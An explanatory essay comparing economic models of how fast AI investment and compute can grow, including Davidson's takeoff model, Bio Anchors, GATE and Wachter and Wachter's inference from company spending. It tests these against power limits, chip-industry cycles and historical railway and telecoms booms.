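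Electric power may limit AI training more than chip supply does by 2030. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI estimated that factories could supply the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 processors, enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. That is more than four times the overall estimate, so chips were not the tightest constraint. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI also estimated that a training run could draw 1–5 gigawatts from a local power supply, or 2–45 gigawatts if developers spread it over many sites.

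In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's view that companies could probably get the chips and the money but might run short of power. Only 1–5 gigawatts is available locally, so a developer would probably have to divide the machine between sites. Davidson's growth rate for computing capacity is based on chip production alone, so it would be too high if power shortages delayed the use of new chips.

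Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre and its power plant take two to three years to build, about the same as Wei's figure for a chip factory. Power need not slow companies down if they plan power plants and chip factories together. The risk is that they order chips before arranging the power. Wei says TSMC checks the progress of customers' data centres so that its chips don't end up in storage.

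### Why the industry booms and busts

Chip sales rise and fall in cycles because demand can change within months, while factories take years to build. During a shortage, customers tend to order more than they need to secure supplies, which makes demand look larger than it is. Wei said he believed what each customer told him, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If manufacturers build enough factories to meet every request, many open at about the same time and produce too many chips. Most of a chip factory's cost is its building and machines, so owners usually keep producing even when prices fall.

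Chip sales can also fall while customers are still expanding. Suppose data centres hold 1,000 chips and their owners want 50% more, so they buy 500. The next year they want only 25% more than their 1,500, so they buy 375, and sales fall by a quarter. Replacement of old chips would soften the fall, but a manufacturer that had built factories for continued 50% growth would still have far too many.

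This is why Wei said he was nervous about TSMC's capex plan in early 2026, when it was $52–56 billion. He spent months talking to customers, and to their customers, to check that demand was real. TSMC has since raised the budget, but Wei said in July that he wasn't sure whether demand would dip before 2030. Market analyst Zavier Wong warns in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that chipmakers would quickly feel any cut in spending by the biggest buyers, whether from financing costs or from AI developers slowing their work.

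A growth rate measured during an upswing leaves out the slump that may follow. TSMC's revenue grew 29% a year from 2019 to 2021 but only about 10% a year in the previous eight years, so it averaged 14% over the full decade. Ten years at 29% would multiply revenue by about 13, while ten years at 14% would multiply it by about four. TSMC expected growth to slow after the current boom, forecasting in May that chip-industry revenue would pass $1 trillion in 2026 and reach $1.5 trillion in 2030, or growth of at most about 11% a year (Taipei Times, 2026). That forecast may already be too low, since the trade body WSTS expects $1.9 trillion in 2027, but soaring memory prices explain much of the difference.

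The long-run average has the opposite fault for Davidson's purpose, because it includes years when manufacturers could have made more chips but had too few buyers. He wants to know how fast they can expand when demand is unlimited, so an upswing may be the better comparison for a three-year takeoff. But manufacturers often begin an upswing with idle machines and unsold chips, which let them increase sales before any new factory opens. By late 2026, TSMC had little spare capacity for advanced chips and few in stock, so meeting a further surge in demand would mostly require new factories.

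## Where spending growth stops: ceilings, railways and telecoms

No sector can outgrow the economy forever. In Davidson's data, chip sales were about 0.65% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. If they grew 22% a year while GWP grew 3%, they would overtake GWP after about 27 years. Modellers therefore set a ceiling, a share of output at which AI spending stops growing faster than the economy.

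### The ceilings in use

Cotra's Bio Anchors limits spending on the largest training run to 1% of US GDP. The FTM limits the world's yearly spending on computing to 10% of GWP and on hardware research to 3%. It also lets one run use at most about 10% of the world's computing capacity, which implies a limit of about 1% of GWP per run. This is about four times Cotra's limit, since the US produces roughly a quarter of the world's output.

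Davidson derives the 10% from wages. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he notes that workers receive about 60% of GDP and suggests that people might pay a similar share to rent chips once AI does the work of human brains. He lowers this to 10%, without giving a calculation, because running AI involves other costs and because a shortage of physical inputs could make AI's work worth less than people earn today.

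Davidson's draft still uses an older ceiling of 30% in places. Just after stating the 10% figure, he asks "Why 30%?", and in a footnote he uses 30% to conclude that a single run could cost 3% of GWP. The research ceiling also depends on the old figure. He assumes that chip revenue is heading for $30 trillion a year and that revenue stays at six times research spending, which gives $5 trillion for research. He then halves this because the whole world spends only about $2 trillion on research.

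In his data, revenue is nearly eight times research spending ($550 billion to $70 billion). With that ratio and a computing ceiling of $10 trillion, research spending would stop growing at about $1.3 trillion, or 1.5% of GWP. At 17% growth a year, it would reach that level in 17 years and his figure of $2.5 trillion in 21, so the inconsistency hardly matters for a takeoff that lasts a few years.

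The time spending takes to reach a ceiling depends on how much faster it grows than the economy:

years = ln(ceiling / starting share) / (growth of spending − growth of GWP)

With spending growing 22% and GWP 3%, the results are:

| Starting point | Share of GWP | Years to 3% | Years to 10% | Years to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales in Davidson's data | 0.024% | 26 | 32 | 38 |
| All chip sales in Davidson's data | 0.65% | 8 | 14 | 20 |
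| A hypothetical later start | 1% | 6 | 12 | 18 |

Davidson says that in the FTM, full automation usually comes before computing reaches 10% of GWP. His central forecast puts about six years between recognition and full automation, long enough for computing's share of GWP to triple at these rates. The 10% ceiling would therefore interrupt growth before full automation only if computing already took more than 3% of GWP at recognition. If the ceiling were half as high, spending would reach it 3.6 years sooner, whatever the starting share.

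The ceiling also rises with the economy. Davidson expects that AI able to do all cognitive work would make GWP grow at least 30% a year. Spending that grew only 22% a year would then fall as a share of output and never reach the ceiling.

The wage argument applies once AI does a large part of people's work and customers pay for it. Before then, investors have to buy the chips and wait for the income, and past investment booms are better evidence than wages of how much they will risk.

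*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a history of Britain's railway booms, gives two precedents for single projects as large as Cotra's limit. Private investors paid about £5 million for the London and Birmingham Railway in the 1830s, roughly 1% of Britain's GDP. The US government spent a similar share of GDP on the Panama Canal. But the railway took five years to build, so it cost only about 0.2% of GDP a year, and the canal took longer. A training run might last a few months, though its owner could use the chips for other work afterwards.

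### Britain's Railway Mania

Railway building in the 1840s was much larger than any single project. The growth rates in this table, calculated from Odlyzko's data, are continuous:

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Growth | Miles in service | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 1.0% | −12% | 2,044 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 4% | 2,148 | 2,328 |
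| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 96% | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 83% | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 38% | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | −28% | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | −29% | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | −64% | 6,621 | 1,918 |

Railway investment grew 55% a year between 1843 and 1847, two and a half times the rate Davidson assumes for chip production. Rising prices explain about five percentage points of this. Investment then fell 70% in three years. Over the whole cycle from 1843 to 1850, it grew 14% a year. In 1860 it was still a quarter of its 1847 level.

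Railways took half of all British investment in 1847, but investment outside railways still doubled between 1843 and 1847, from £22 million to £44 million. Britain was recovering from a depression in 1843, so idle workers and savings probably made this easier.

Spending also continued long after investors had lost their enthusiasm. Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 4,538 miles in 1846 but only 1,354 in 1847, the year spending peaked. In 1850 it authorised eight miles, yet companies spent as much as in 1845. Odlyzko explains that investors preferred small returns from a finished line to nothing from an abandoned one.

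The Mania shows that a country can spend 7% of its output on one technology without a government ordering it to. It is a weaker precedent for the FTM's 10%, because that figure is a share of world output. Investment of all kinds makes up roughly a quarter of GWP, so a computing boom of that size would take about two fifths of all investment. Railways took a larger share of investment in Britain, but the computing boom would require every large economy to take part.

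Totals over several years can make the precedent look larger than it was. Odlyzko estimates that spending over the whole Railway Mania, which lasted about five years, was equivalent to $4–5 trillion in the modern United States, and that spending in the peak year was equivalent to about $1.1 trillion.

### American booms and Vanguard's chart

Railway construction in the United States boomed and collapsed three times between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). In the largest boom, in the early 1870s, spending peaked at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the historian Richard White, who blames the transcontinental railways for bankruptcies, financial crises and two depressions.

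A chart from the investment company Vanguard compares AI with four American booms. Vanguard (2025) first published it in December 2025, in its economic and market outlook for 2026. The chart plots how much each boom added to a sector's share of real GDP. The sizes below are approximate and come from a later version of the chart by Vanguard:

| US boom | Start | Time to peak | Rise in share of GDP |
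|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1850 | 4 years 9 months | 1.3 points |
| Car manufacturing | 1946 | 5 years | 1.3 points |
| Oil and gas | 1980 | 3 years 9 months | 1.2 points |
| Telecoms | 1995 | 5 years 6 months | 1.2 points |

British railway spending rose by more than six percentage points in four years, about five times as much as any of these. The exact timing of the American railway peak deserves little weight, because nobody compiled quarterly national accounts in the 1850s.

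The growth rate implied by a rise in share depends on the starting share. If telecoms' share of GDP started at 1%, it grew about 14% a year, and if it started at 2%, it grew about 9%. The US economy was growing roughly 4% a year, so telecoms spending would have grown 18% or 13% a year, both below Davidson's 22%.

Vanguard's telecoms line seems to cover more than telecoms companies. Vanguard also reports that these companies accounted for 11% of US business investment in 2000. Business investment was then about 14% of GDP, so telecoms companies invested about 1.5% of GDP. If their investment had risen by 1.2 points, it would have started at only 0.3% of GDP, which is implausible for an established industry. GMT8 Press' *Learning From History* reports an estimate by Dhaval Joshi of the firm BCA Research that all US technology investment reached 6.4% of GDP around the internet bubble. The telecoms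 precedent could therefore support a ceiling of about 1.5% or 6.4% of GDP, depending on which spending counts.

The car boom is harder still to interpret. Vanguard lists the five industries that invested most in 1949, and carmaking isn't among them. The fifth accounted for 5% of business investment, and business investment was about a tenth of GDP, so carmakers were probably investing less than 0.5% of GDP. That is hard to reconcile with a rise of 1.3 percentage points by 1951, so the line may measure car production rather than investment in car factories. American carmakers were also returning to a market they had barely supplied during the war, so the chart is weak evidence of how fast a new industry can raise capital.

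Vanguard concludes that such booms typically peak after four to six years. It dates the start of the AI boom to the third quarter of 2022, which would put the peak between 2026 and 2028. Joshi also argues from past booms and expects the surge to end in 2026. In Davidson's original forecast, recognition doesn't come until around 2034. If these analogies hold, the present boom would be over well before then, and recognition would have to start a second one. But Vanguard chose the start dates and the four booms, and all four had visible peaks, so the sample can't show how often investment keeps growing.

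### Who paid, and whether customers came

British railways raised nearly all their money from individuals, who bought shares directly. In the 1990s, telecoms companies relied on heavy borrowing, and several, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt after the boom. Both kinds of funding could disappear when investors or lenders lost confidence.

Large technology companies have paid for much of the AI boom from their own profits. Fortune notes that this reassured investors until recently, and that they expected AI developers with much smaller revenues to raise money easily on the stock market or from sovereign wealth funds. In Vanguard's outlook, analysts expected the companies behind the build-out to have $2.4 trillion in cash available from 2025 to 2027, after share buybacks, and to invest $2.1 trillion, which would leave one eighth of the cash. Vanguard also saw companies turning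 to leases, loans and supplier credit.

Funding a boom from profits protects it from a sudden panic among lenders, but also limits it. If investment grows faster than profits, companies eventually need outside money, which makes the boom more like earlier ones. This limit could apply long before spending on computing reached 10% of GWP, and would depend more on the finances of a few companies than on the size of the world economy.

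Railways attracted customers, but too slowly for investors. Total railway revenue almost tripled between 1843 and 1850, while the capital invested rose 3.6-fold. Revenue per mile fell 27% between 1845 and 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856. Investors had hoped for profits of 10% a year, but in 1850 revenue before running costs was only about 5% of the capital invested. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares that had been issued at £50 and had once reached £120. By the end of 1849 they were worth £20.

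Odlyzko argues that reliable traffic estimates could have warned investors. But an earlier boom had misled them. Railway investment had grown tenfold between 1834 and 1839, to 2% of GDP, and then fallen by more than half. A few years later the lines built in that boom were doing well, so people concluded that it had ended too soon. Neither early losses nor a previous recovery is therefore good evidence of whether demand will eventually arrive.

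The wider economy gained far more than many shareholders did. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) finds that railways substantially raised American productivity. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, reports from an earlier version of that work that US GDP in 1890 would have been 25% lower without railways. *Railroad Infrastructure Investments and Economic Development in the Antebellum United States* (Pereira, Pereira and Hausman, 2017) estimates that each extra dollar of railway investment before the Civil War eventually added $4.20 to output. If the railways lasted ten years, that is a return of 15.5% a year.

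These gains don't automatically pay for the next round of building. A railway company received only what it charged its customers, while merchants and farmers kept the rest. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the same problem for AI, which can survive as a technology even if future cash flows never justify what investors paid.

### What a bust would do to the forecast

In the FTM, spending after recognition can only rise until it reaches the ceiling. A bust like Britain's would change the forecast considerably. Suppose chips and algorithms each improve 30% a year. If spending on the largest run grew 22% a year as expected, effective compute would grow 82% a year and rise nearly 12-fold in three years. If spending instead fell 40% a year for three years, as railway investment did after 1847, effective compute would grow 20% a year and rise 1.8-fold over the same period.

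If the old growth rate then returned, every later milestone would come about 2.3 years late. A quick rebound to the earlier spending path would shorten the delay. A slump as long as the one in British railway building would lengthen it, because developers would have to rely on better chips and algorithms alone.

America had three railway busts in 27 years, which suggests roughly one every nine years, or an 11% chance in any year. At that rate, the chance of at least one bust in the six years between recognition and full automation would be about half. Allowing for this risk would delay the average forecast by roughly a year. The risk might be lower after recognition, since AI would already be doing valuable work, and higher before it, when investors are still relying on expected income. A bust before recognition would also delay it, because AI would take longer to reach the 6% trigger.

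A bust can leave useful infrastructure behind. Britain had 68% more railway in service in 1850 than in 1847, even though investment had collapsed. The research note *The Capex Cycle* (2026) points out that fibre-optic cable from the telecoms boom was eventually used too, but warns that short-lived hardware makes up a larger share of the cost of AI.

Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than track. Davidson assumes they last about two years. With that lifespan, if chip purchases rose and fell as British railway investment did, the number of chips in use would drop by half between 1848 and 1850. If chips lasted four years, the number would drop by only 13% from its peak. Better chips would also soften the decline. If computation per dollar grew at a continuous rate of 25% a year, total computing capacity would fall by about a fifth even with two-year lifespans.

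Data-centre buildings, power connections and chip factories are the more durable parts of the build-out. A developer that survived the bust could fill an empty data centre with new chips much faster than it could build one. Factories with too few orders would also cut prices. If spending on chips fell 70% but prices halved, the number of chips sold would fall only 40%. Spending growth would then overstate the damage to AI progress, just as it overstates progress when a shortage raises prices.

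The infrastructure that remains may still be badly suited to later needs. Odlyzko (2016) discusses Mark Casson's estimate that Britain could have had an equally useful railway network in 1914 with 25–35% less cost and mileage. Much of the waste dated from the 1830s and 1840s, when promoters misunderstood what kind of traffic railways would carry. Data centres designed for one way of training AI could have the same problem if methods changed, although their power connections would keep much of their value.

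Investors can also return after a crash. Britain had another railway boom in the 1860s, and Odlyzko finds that it involved about as much real investment as the one in the 1840s, though considerably less relative to the size of the economy. It came more than a decade after the crash, and that gap is longer than the period from recognition to full automation in Davidson's forecast.

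## Models that calculate investment or extrapolate it

In the FTM, spending accelerates at the recognition point whether or not the investment would be profitable, which Davidson concedes is a weakness. Other researchers have tried to tie investment to its expected returns. Epoch AI's GATE model calculates how much a perfectly informed planner would spend on AI. Two finance researchers instead start from what companies already spend and infer what they must expect from AI.

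### How GATE chooses investment

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, set out the model, whose name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. It contains no companies. A social planner, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole world economy, divides each year's output among five uses:

output = consumption + computing hardware + hardware research + software research + other capital

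The planner wants to make households as well off as possible over many decades, and chooses the plan that maximises

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth (0.25% a year by default) and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year). The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Its default is 1.45, so an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to people whose consumption has doubled.

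Households can't consume the money the planner spends on chips, so the planner invests only if the return is high enough. In standard growth theory, a planner with this objective requires an annual return of β + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption grows 3% a year, the required return is about 9%. If it grows 20%, the required return is 34%, because people who will soon be much richer gain little from saving more. GATE therefore has a restraint on investment that the FTM lacks.

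The planner's investment yields effective compute, which can train more capable AI or run existing AI. Above a starting threshold, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do all of them. Running more AI supplies more "digital workers" for the tasks AI can already do. The planner chooses how to divide compute between training and running AI, so GATE also calculates the size of the largest training run, whereas Davidson assumes a growth rate for that run's share of world capacity.

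Research is an expensive way to get more effective compute in this model, so a planner who wants it quickly has to buy more chips. Erdil and colleagues adopt Davidson's estimate of the returns to hardware research, but they assume that doubling a research budget raises the amount of research by only 27%, and they also allow for duplicated work. Under these assumptions, spending 100 times as much on hardware research makes chips improve only 1.9 times as fast.

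### The cost of expanding quickly

If nothing prevented it, the planner would buy all the desired chips at once. Economists usually rule this out with an adjustment cost, an extra cost that rises with the speed of expansion. Rearranged slightly, GATE's formula for computing hardware is:

cost relative to the normal price = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

In this formula, x is the capacity added in a year as a share of the existing stock, a is a timescale in years, and χ sets how steeply the cost rises. The defaults are a = 2 and χ = 4. The model also assumes that 30% of the stock wears out each year, based on how long 18,688 graphics processors lasted in the Titan supercomputer. Together, these values give:

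| Capacity added in a year | Net growth of the stock | Cost relative to the normal price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 20% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 70% | 10 times |
| 150% | 120% | 21 times |
| 200% | 170% | 39 times |

The two-year timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. The average time from the start of construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. The exponent of 4 has much weaker support. Erdil and colleagues use an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and judge that chip production must be considerably harder to expand because its supply chain is complicated. They consider exponents from 3 to 5 plausible. Across that range, the cost of adding 100% in a year is 4 to 24 times the normal price.

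Recent experience suggests that the default is too steep. AI computing capacity has recently grown by 119% a year, and at that rate the formula gives a price for new chips of about 21 times normal. But the paper takes its normal price from Nvidia's H100 processor, at about $40,000, and buyers paid roughly that much while capacity was growing this fast. Prices stayed near normal partly because AI chips were displacing other products in existing factories, so the formula may fit better once that is no longer possible.

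Steep adjustment costs also make spending in GATE a poor measure of the number of chips. If capacity is already growing at its recent pace and the planner raises hardware spending 100-fold, from $200 billion to $20 trillion a year, it gets only about four times as many chips. The rest of the extra money goes on the cost of expanding quickly. Davidson avoids this problem by counting chips and leaving out price rises.

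### Why the planner invests so much

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that under GATE's default settings, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of GWP. That is about 66 times what the five largest American technology investors spent on capital projects that year. The world saves roughly 27% of its output, or $30 trillion, so GATE's planner would put five sixths of usual saving into AI. If investment grew from its actual level at 22% a year, the rate Davidson assumes for chip production, it would take 19 years to reach the planner's level.

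GATE's planner also spends before AI produces much of value, without needing evidence like the FTM's 6% trigger. Epoch AI explains that the planner moves resources from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres in anticipation of later returns.

Potlogea and Ho attribute the result to how much full automation would be worth. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. Bringing full automation forward by a year would therefore be worth up to $50 trillion. If full automation were ten years away and the planner required a 9% return, that gain would be worth about $20 trillion today. Investing $25 trillion in one year would then pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by about 15 months.

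This reasoning depends on knowing that full automation will come and how much compute it needs. Erdil and colleagues call the planner "omniscient" about the path of automation, but no investor has that knowledge. GATE also assumes that AI can replace people in every task without additional equipment such as robots, which makes the gains from full automation larger and easier to achieve.

An optional setting makes the planner less certain about how compute relates to automation. The planner then considers several possible relationships, which are identical at first. In one, automation continues until AI can do everything. In the others, it stops at some lower level however much compute the planner adds. The planner assigns each possibility a probability, chooses the plan with the best average outcome, and drops possibilities as events rule them out.

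Potlogea and Ho give the planner a 50% chance that automation can never exceed 30% of tasks. They also cut the perceived returns to research tenfold, to represent the benefits that spill over to other firms. Together, these changes lower first-year AI investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%, or $16 trillion, which is still more than 40 times the actual figure. Nearly all of the fall comes from the uncertainty about automation, since the change to research returns has almost no effect on its own.

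The uncertainty setting produces something close to a recognition point. While AI automates less than 30% of tasks, the planner continues to assign a 50% chance to full automation being possible. Once AI passes 30%, the planner becomes certain that it is possible and has a strong reason to invest more. The date of this change follows from the planner's beliefs, whereas Davidson has to choose a threshold. But the simulation always allows full automation. If automation could actually stop, the model would sometimes produce a bust.

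Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the model and actual spending as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, or follow convention. They accept that investors may see something important that the model leaves out, and say they can't identify the main cause.

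A reviewer of GATE points out that, even without spillovers from research, a planner's choices match a market's only if the market is sufficiently complete, meaning that people can trade and insure everything that matters to them. Real AI investors can't do this. The reviewer also doubts that companies necessarily do too little AI research. Competition for a dominant position can push firms to spend more than is worthwhile, and AI developers bear only part of the risk they create. A planner who took that whole risk into account might want less investment than companies choose.

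The size of the gap gives more reason to doubt the model than to doubt investors. With the same default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and its growth and investment forecasts depend on each other. Epoch AI says that GATE's results are not its own forecasts and are most useful for understanding general patterns. It also warns that the software sometimes fails to find the best plan, and advises users to change the settings slightly when a result looks odd.

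Still, GATE shows that investors who were confident of full automation could have good reason to spend far more than they do now, even if large price rises consumed much of the money. This supports Davidson's general idea that investment would surge once investors recognized AI's potential, but it doesn't support any particular speed for the surge. The model's planner is fully convinced from the first year, so GATE provides little evidence about how quickly real investors would become convinced.

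GATE doesn't settle Davidson's worry about profits either, because its planner counts every benefit to households, while a company would count only what it can charge. If AI developers could keep a tenth of the $50 trillion, bringing full automation forward by a year would be worth at most $5 trillion to them, too little to justify investing $25 trillion in a single year.

### Working backwards from company spending

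Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the actual investment of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They assume that these firms would not spend so much unless they expected at least to break even, and calculate that AI productivity would have to increase by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending.

The calculation treats the boom as a single jump in productivity that took place before 2024:

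1. In 2022, before the boom, the five firms invested $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that this just replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the firms owned about $620 billion of it.
2. When productivity jumps, equipment earns more than the firms require, so they buy more until the return falls back to its old level. In this model, a productivity increase by a factor of m makes them want m times as much equipment.
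3. Between 2024 and 2027, the firms therefore have to replace $155 billion of old equipment, add (m − 1) × $620 billion, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the three remaining years.
4. Wachter and Wachter put total investment over the four years at $2,452 billion. The sum in step 3 equals that amount when m is about 2.7.

With this value, the desired stock is about $1,670 billion. The firms spend about $1,050 billion on expansion and $1,250 billion on replacing equipment from the larger stock, in addition to the original $155 billion.

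The model assumes that investors require a 15% return on AI equipment, but this number cancels out of the calculation as long as it stays constant. If the required return fell from 15% to 10%, firms would want 22% more equipment even without any improvement in productivity, and the inferred productivity factor would drop from 2.7 to 2.2. Investment driven by cheaper funding could therefore be misread as confidence in AI.

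The factor of 2.7 is rough, since it also depends on how long equipment lasts and how much of the 2022 spending was for AI. If equipment lasted two years, as Davidson assumes for chips, the factor would be 3.4. If half of the 2022 investment went to things like warehouses and offices, and that part stayed constant, the factor would be 4.4. Reasonable changes to these assumptions still leave a large expected boom.

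The greater problem is that companies' spending shows only what their managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers could be wrong, as telecoms companies were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. If customers will not pay for more AI, the investments will lose money and some firms may be unable to repay their debts. The calculation cannot distinguish this case from a real boom, because spending would look the same in both until the revenue arrived or didn't.

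Managers who are right about the technology could still invest too much in total if each expects their own firm to win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter test this by repeating the calculation for each firm as though it were the only survivor. The factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so each firm still seems to expect a large increase in productivity. But this doesn't show that their expectations are compatible. If only two of the five firms succeed, much of the equipment will have been a mistake.

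Managers might also invest too little. Cautious ones may delay large projects, and a firm with little competition may build less capacity in order to keep prices high. In either case, the expected boom would be larger than the calculation suggests.

Potlogea and Ho trust GATE's model of the technology and conclude that investors may be spending too little. Wachter and Wachter instead assume that investors are right and use the same spending to learn about the technology.

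Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what investors expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter consider a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that data centres will soon contain the equivalent of millions of brilliant people working at many times human speed. They represent this as 300 million extra workers, who would add about $52 trillion a year to output. To produce that much, the AI sector would have to grow about 22-fold from its expected level after 2027, which would take roughly three more booms of the same size. Companies' spending to 2027 is therefore consistent with a valuable technology that falls well short of full automation. GATE's planner spends so much more because full automation is certain in the model.

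### Extrapolating from contracts, and what follows

A forecaster can also extend past spending without explaining what drives it. Cotra's Bio Anchors does this for decades ahead, using a fixed growth rate and a ceiling. Wachter and Wachter do it only for 2027. They project $1,090 billion for that year, almost half of their four-year total, although none of the five firms had published a 2027 budget.

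The estimate is based on what the firms had already promised to build or rent. For example, the value of leases that Microsoft had signed but that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Amazon had agreed to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and Anthropic with 5 gigawatts, using Amazon's own chips. Oracle had arranged $50 billion of funding for its next year of construction.

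Contracts are better evidence than a trend line because they are expensive to break. But they cover only a few years, and some depend on customers who still have to raise the money. If investment in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the inferred productivity factor would be 2.4.

For later years, Wachter and Wachter use assumed probabilities instead of contracts. They assume a 50% probability of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. This gives a 25% chance of no further boom, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the probabilities are not estimates. The resulting increase in US output by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points.

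In the simplest version of the model, where firms can adjust at once, investment then swings violently:

| | Investment ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2027 (estimate from contracts and plans) | 1,090 |
| 2028, when firms hope for another boom | 1,715 |
| 2029, if no boom arrives | 741 |
| 2029, if a boom arrives | 5,758 |
| 2031, if no boom has arrived | 441 |

In Wachter and Wachter's model, without another boom, investment in 2031 is 60% below its 2027 level, even though the firms were right about the first one. By then they have the equipment they want and only need to replace what wears out. Investment keeps growing only if investors keep getting good news. Nothing in the FTM produces such a fall in investment.

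These swings are unrealistically large, so Wachter and Wachter also present a smoother version in which firms close a third of the gap between actual and desired equipment each year. They don't use the standard adjustment cost, which would make investment jump after a single piece of good news and then grow more and more slowly. Actual investment growth accelerated each year from 2024 to 2026. Delays in building factories and power plants could explain the acceleration. So could a series of separate pieces of good news, which would fit a gradual recognition of AI's value better than a single date would.

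After 2030, the model uses a 4% yearly chance of a boom, or about one every 25 years. Wachter and Wachter infer this chance from the stock market. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1% of share prices. If investors required an 8% return, they must have expected dividends to grow about 7% a year. A boom adds 169% to productivity, so a 4% chance of one gives average growth of about 7%. The weakness is that most companies in the index are outside the AI sector, and their expected growth may have nothing to do with AI.

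### How fast industry could expand after full automation

Investors' willingness to spend may matter less if industry can't build what they order. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, studies this limit in an economy where AI and robots can already do all work, which is the point where Davidson's takeoff ends. It uses US input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others.

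The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast such an economy could grow with today's production methods once it specialised in making more machines, buildings and power plants. It finds that the economy could double in about a year, or in about two years if people consumed a moderate share of the output. A later part considers changes such as quicker construction and cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. Its central estimate for the fastest possible doubling is four to eight months.

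Today's economy could not start growing that fast, because it makes too few of the goods that production requires. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production could not double within the first two years after full automation, even if the economy reinvested everything beyond current consumption. Energy is the slowest essential industry to expand, whereas output of machinery and metals could double within months. The energy industry is already large, so other industries have little spare output to divert to it, and power plants need a lot of capital.

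The calculation divides the economy into 71 industries and finds the fastest path for all of them together. It holds consumption at today's level, so nobody gets poorer, and produces these times for energy:

| Assumption | Output doubles | Output quadruples | Output rises eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and AI labour costs nothing | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robot and AI labour has a cost | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
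| Labour has a cost, and all equipment runs day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Later doublings are faster because the economy has already built up its machinery and construction industries. Construction delays slow growth throughout. If new plants and equipment take an average of four to six months to become productive, the first doubling takes about four years even when equipment runs day and night.

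Over the first doubling, these times imply energy growth of about 16% a year at normal working hours and 29% at full use. Davidson's 22% for chip production is between the two. Chip production could grow faster than energy for a while, since data centres use only a small part of total energy and newer chips do more with each unit of electricity. But the pace of building power plants would still limit a long computing boom.

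Converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most. Most of them already make things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories. This makes it less likely that a sufficiently determined society could repeat the conversions of the Second World War on a larger scale. However, the calculation covers the whole economy, so there might still be useful conversions within a single industry.

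The study also casts doubt on GATE's assumption that computing capacity can grow at any rate if the planner pays enough. In the input-output calculation, saving more than about 70% of output brings no further acceleration, because the industries that make capital goods are already expanding as fast as they can. Beyond that point, extra money only raises prices.

In a simplified version of the model, investors use 13% of output to build a separate automated economy that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they use only 0.1% of output, it doubles in about twelve years. Cutting the budget by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because automated factories can build more factories. This requires machines that can replace human labour completely. Until then, expansion depends much more on continued outside funding.

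The results are optimistic in assuming that someone coordinates all 71 industries perfectly from the first day. They may be pessimistic in another respect, because investors would probably have started building machinery and power plants before AI could do everything.

### How the models differ

The table compares these methods with the FTM and Bio Anchors.

| Model | Source of the growth rate | Recognition point | What limits growth |
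|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Cotra's projection of spending | None | 1% of US GDP for the largest training run |
| FTM | Davidson's judgement, based on past expansions | When AI automates 6% of cognitive tasks | Speed of chip production, then 10% of GWP |
| GATE, default settings | The planner's best plan for households | None, because the planner knows the path of automation from the start | Rising cost of fast expansion, and households' wish to consume now |
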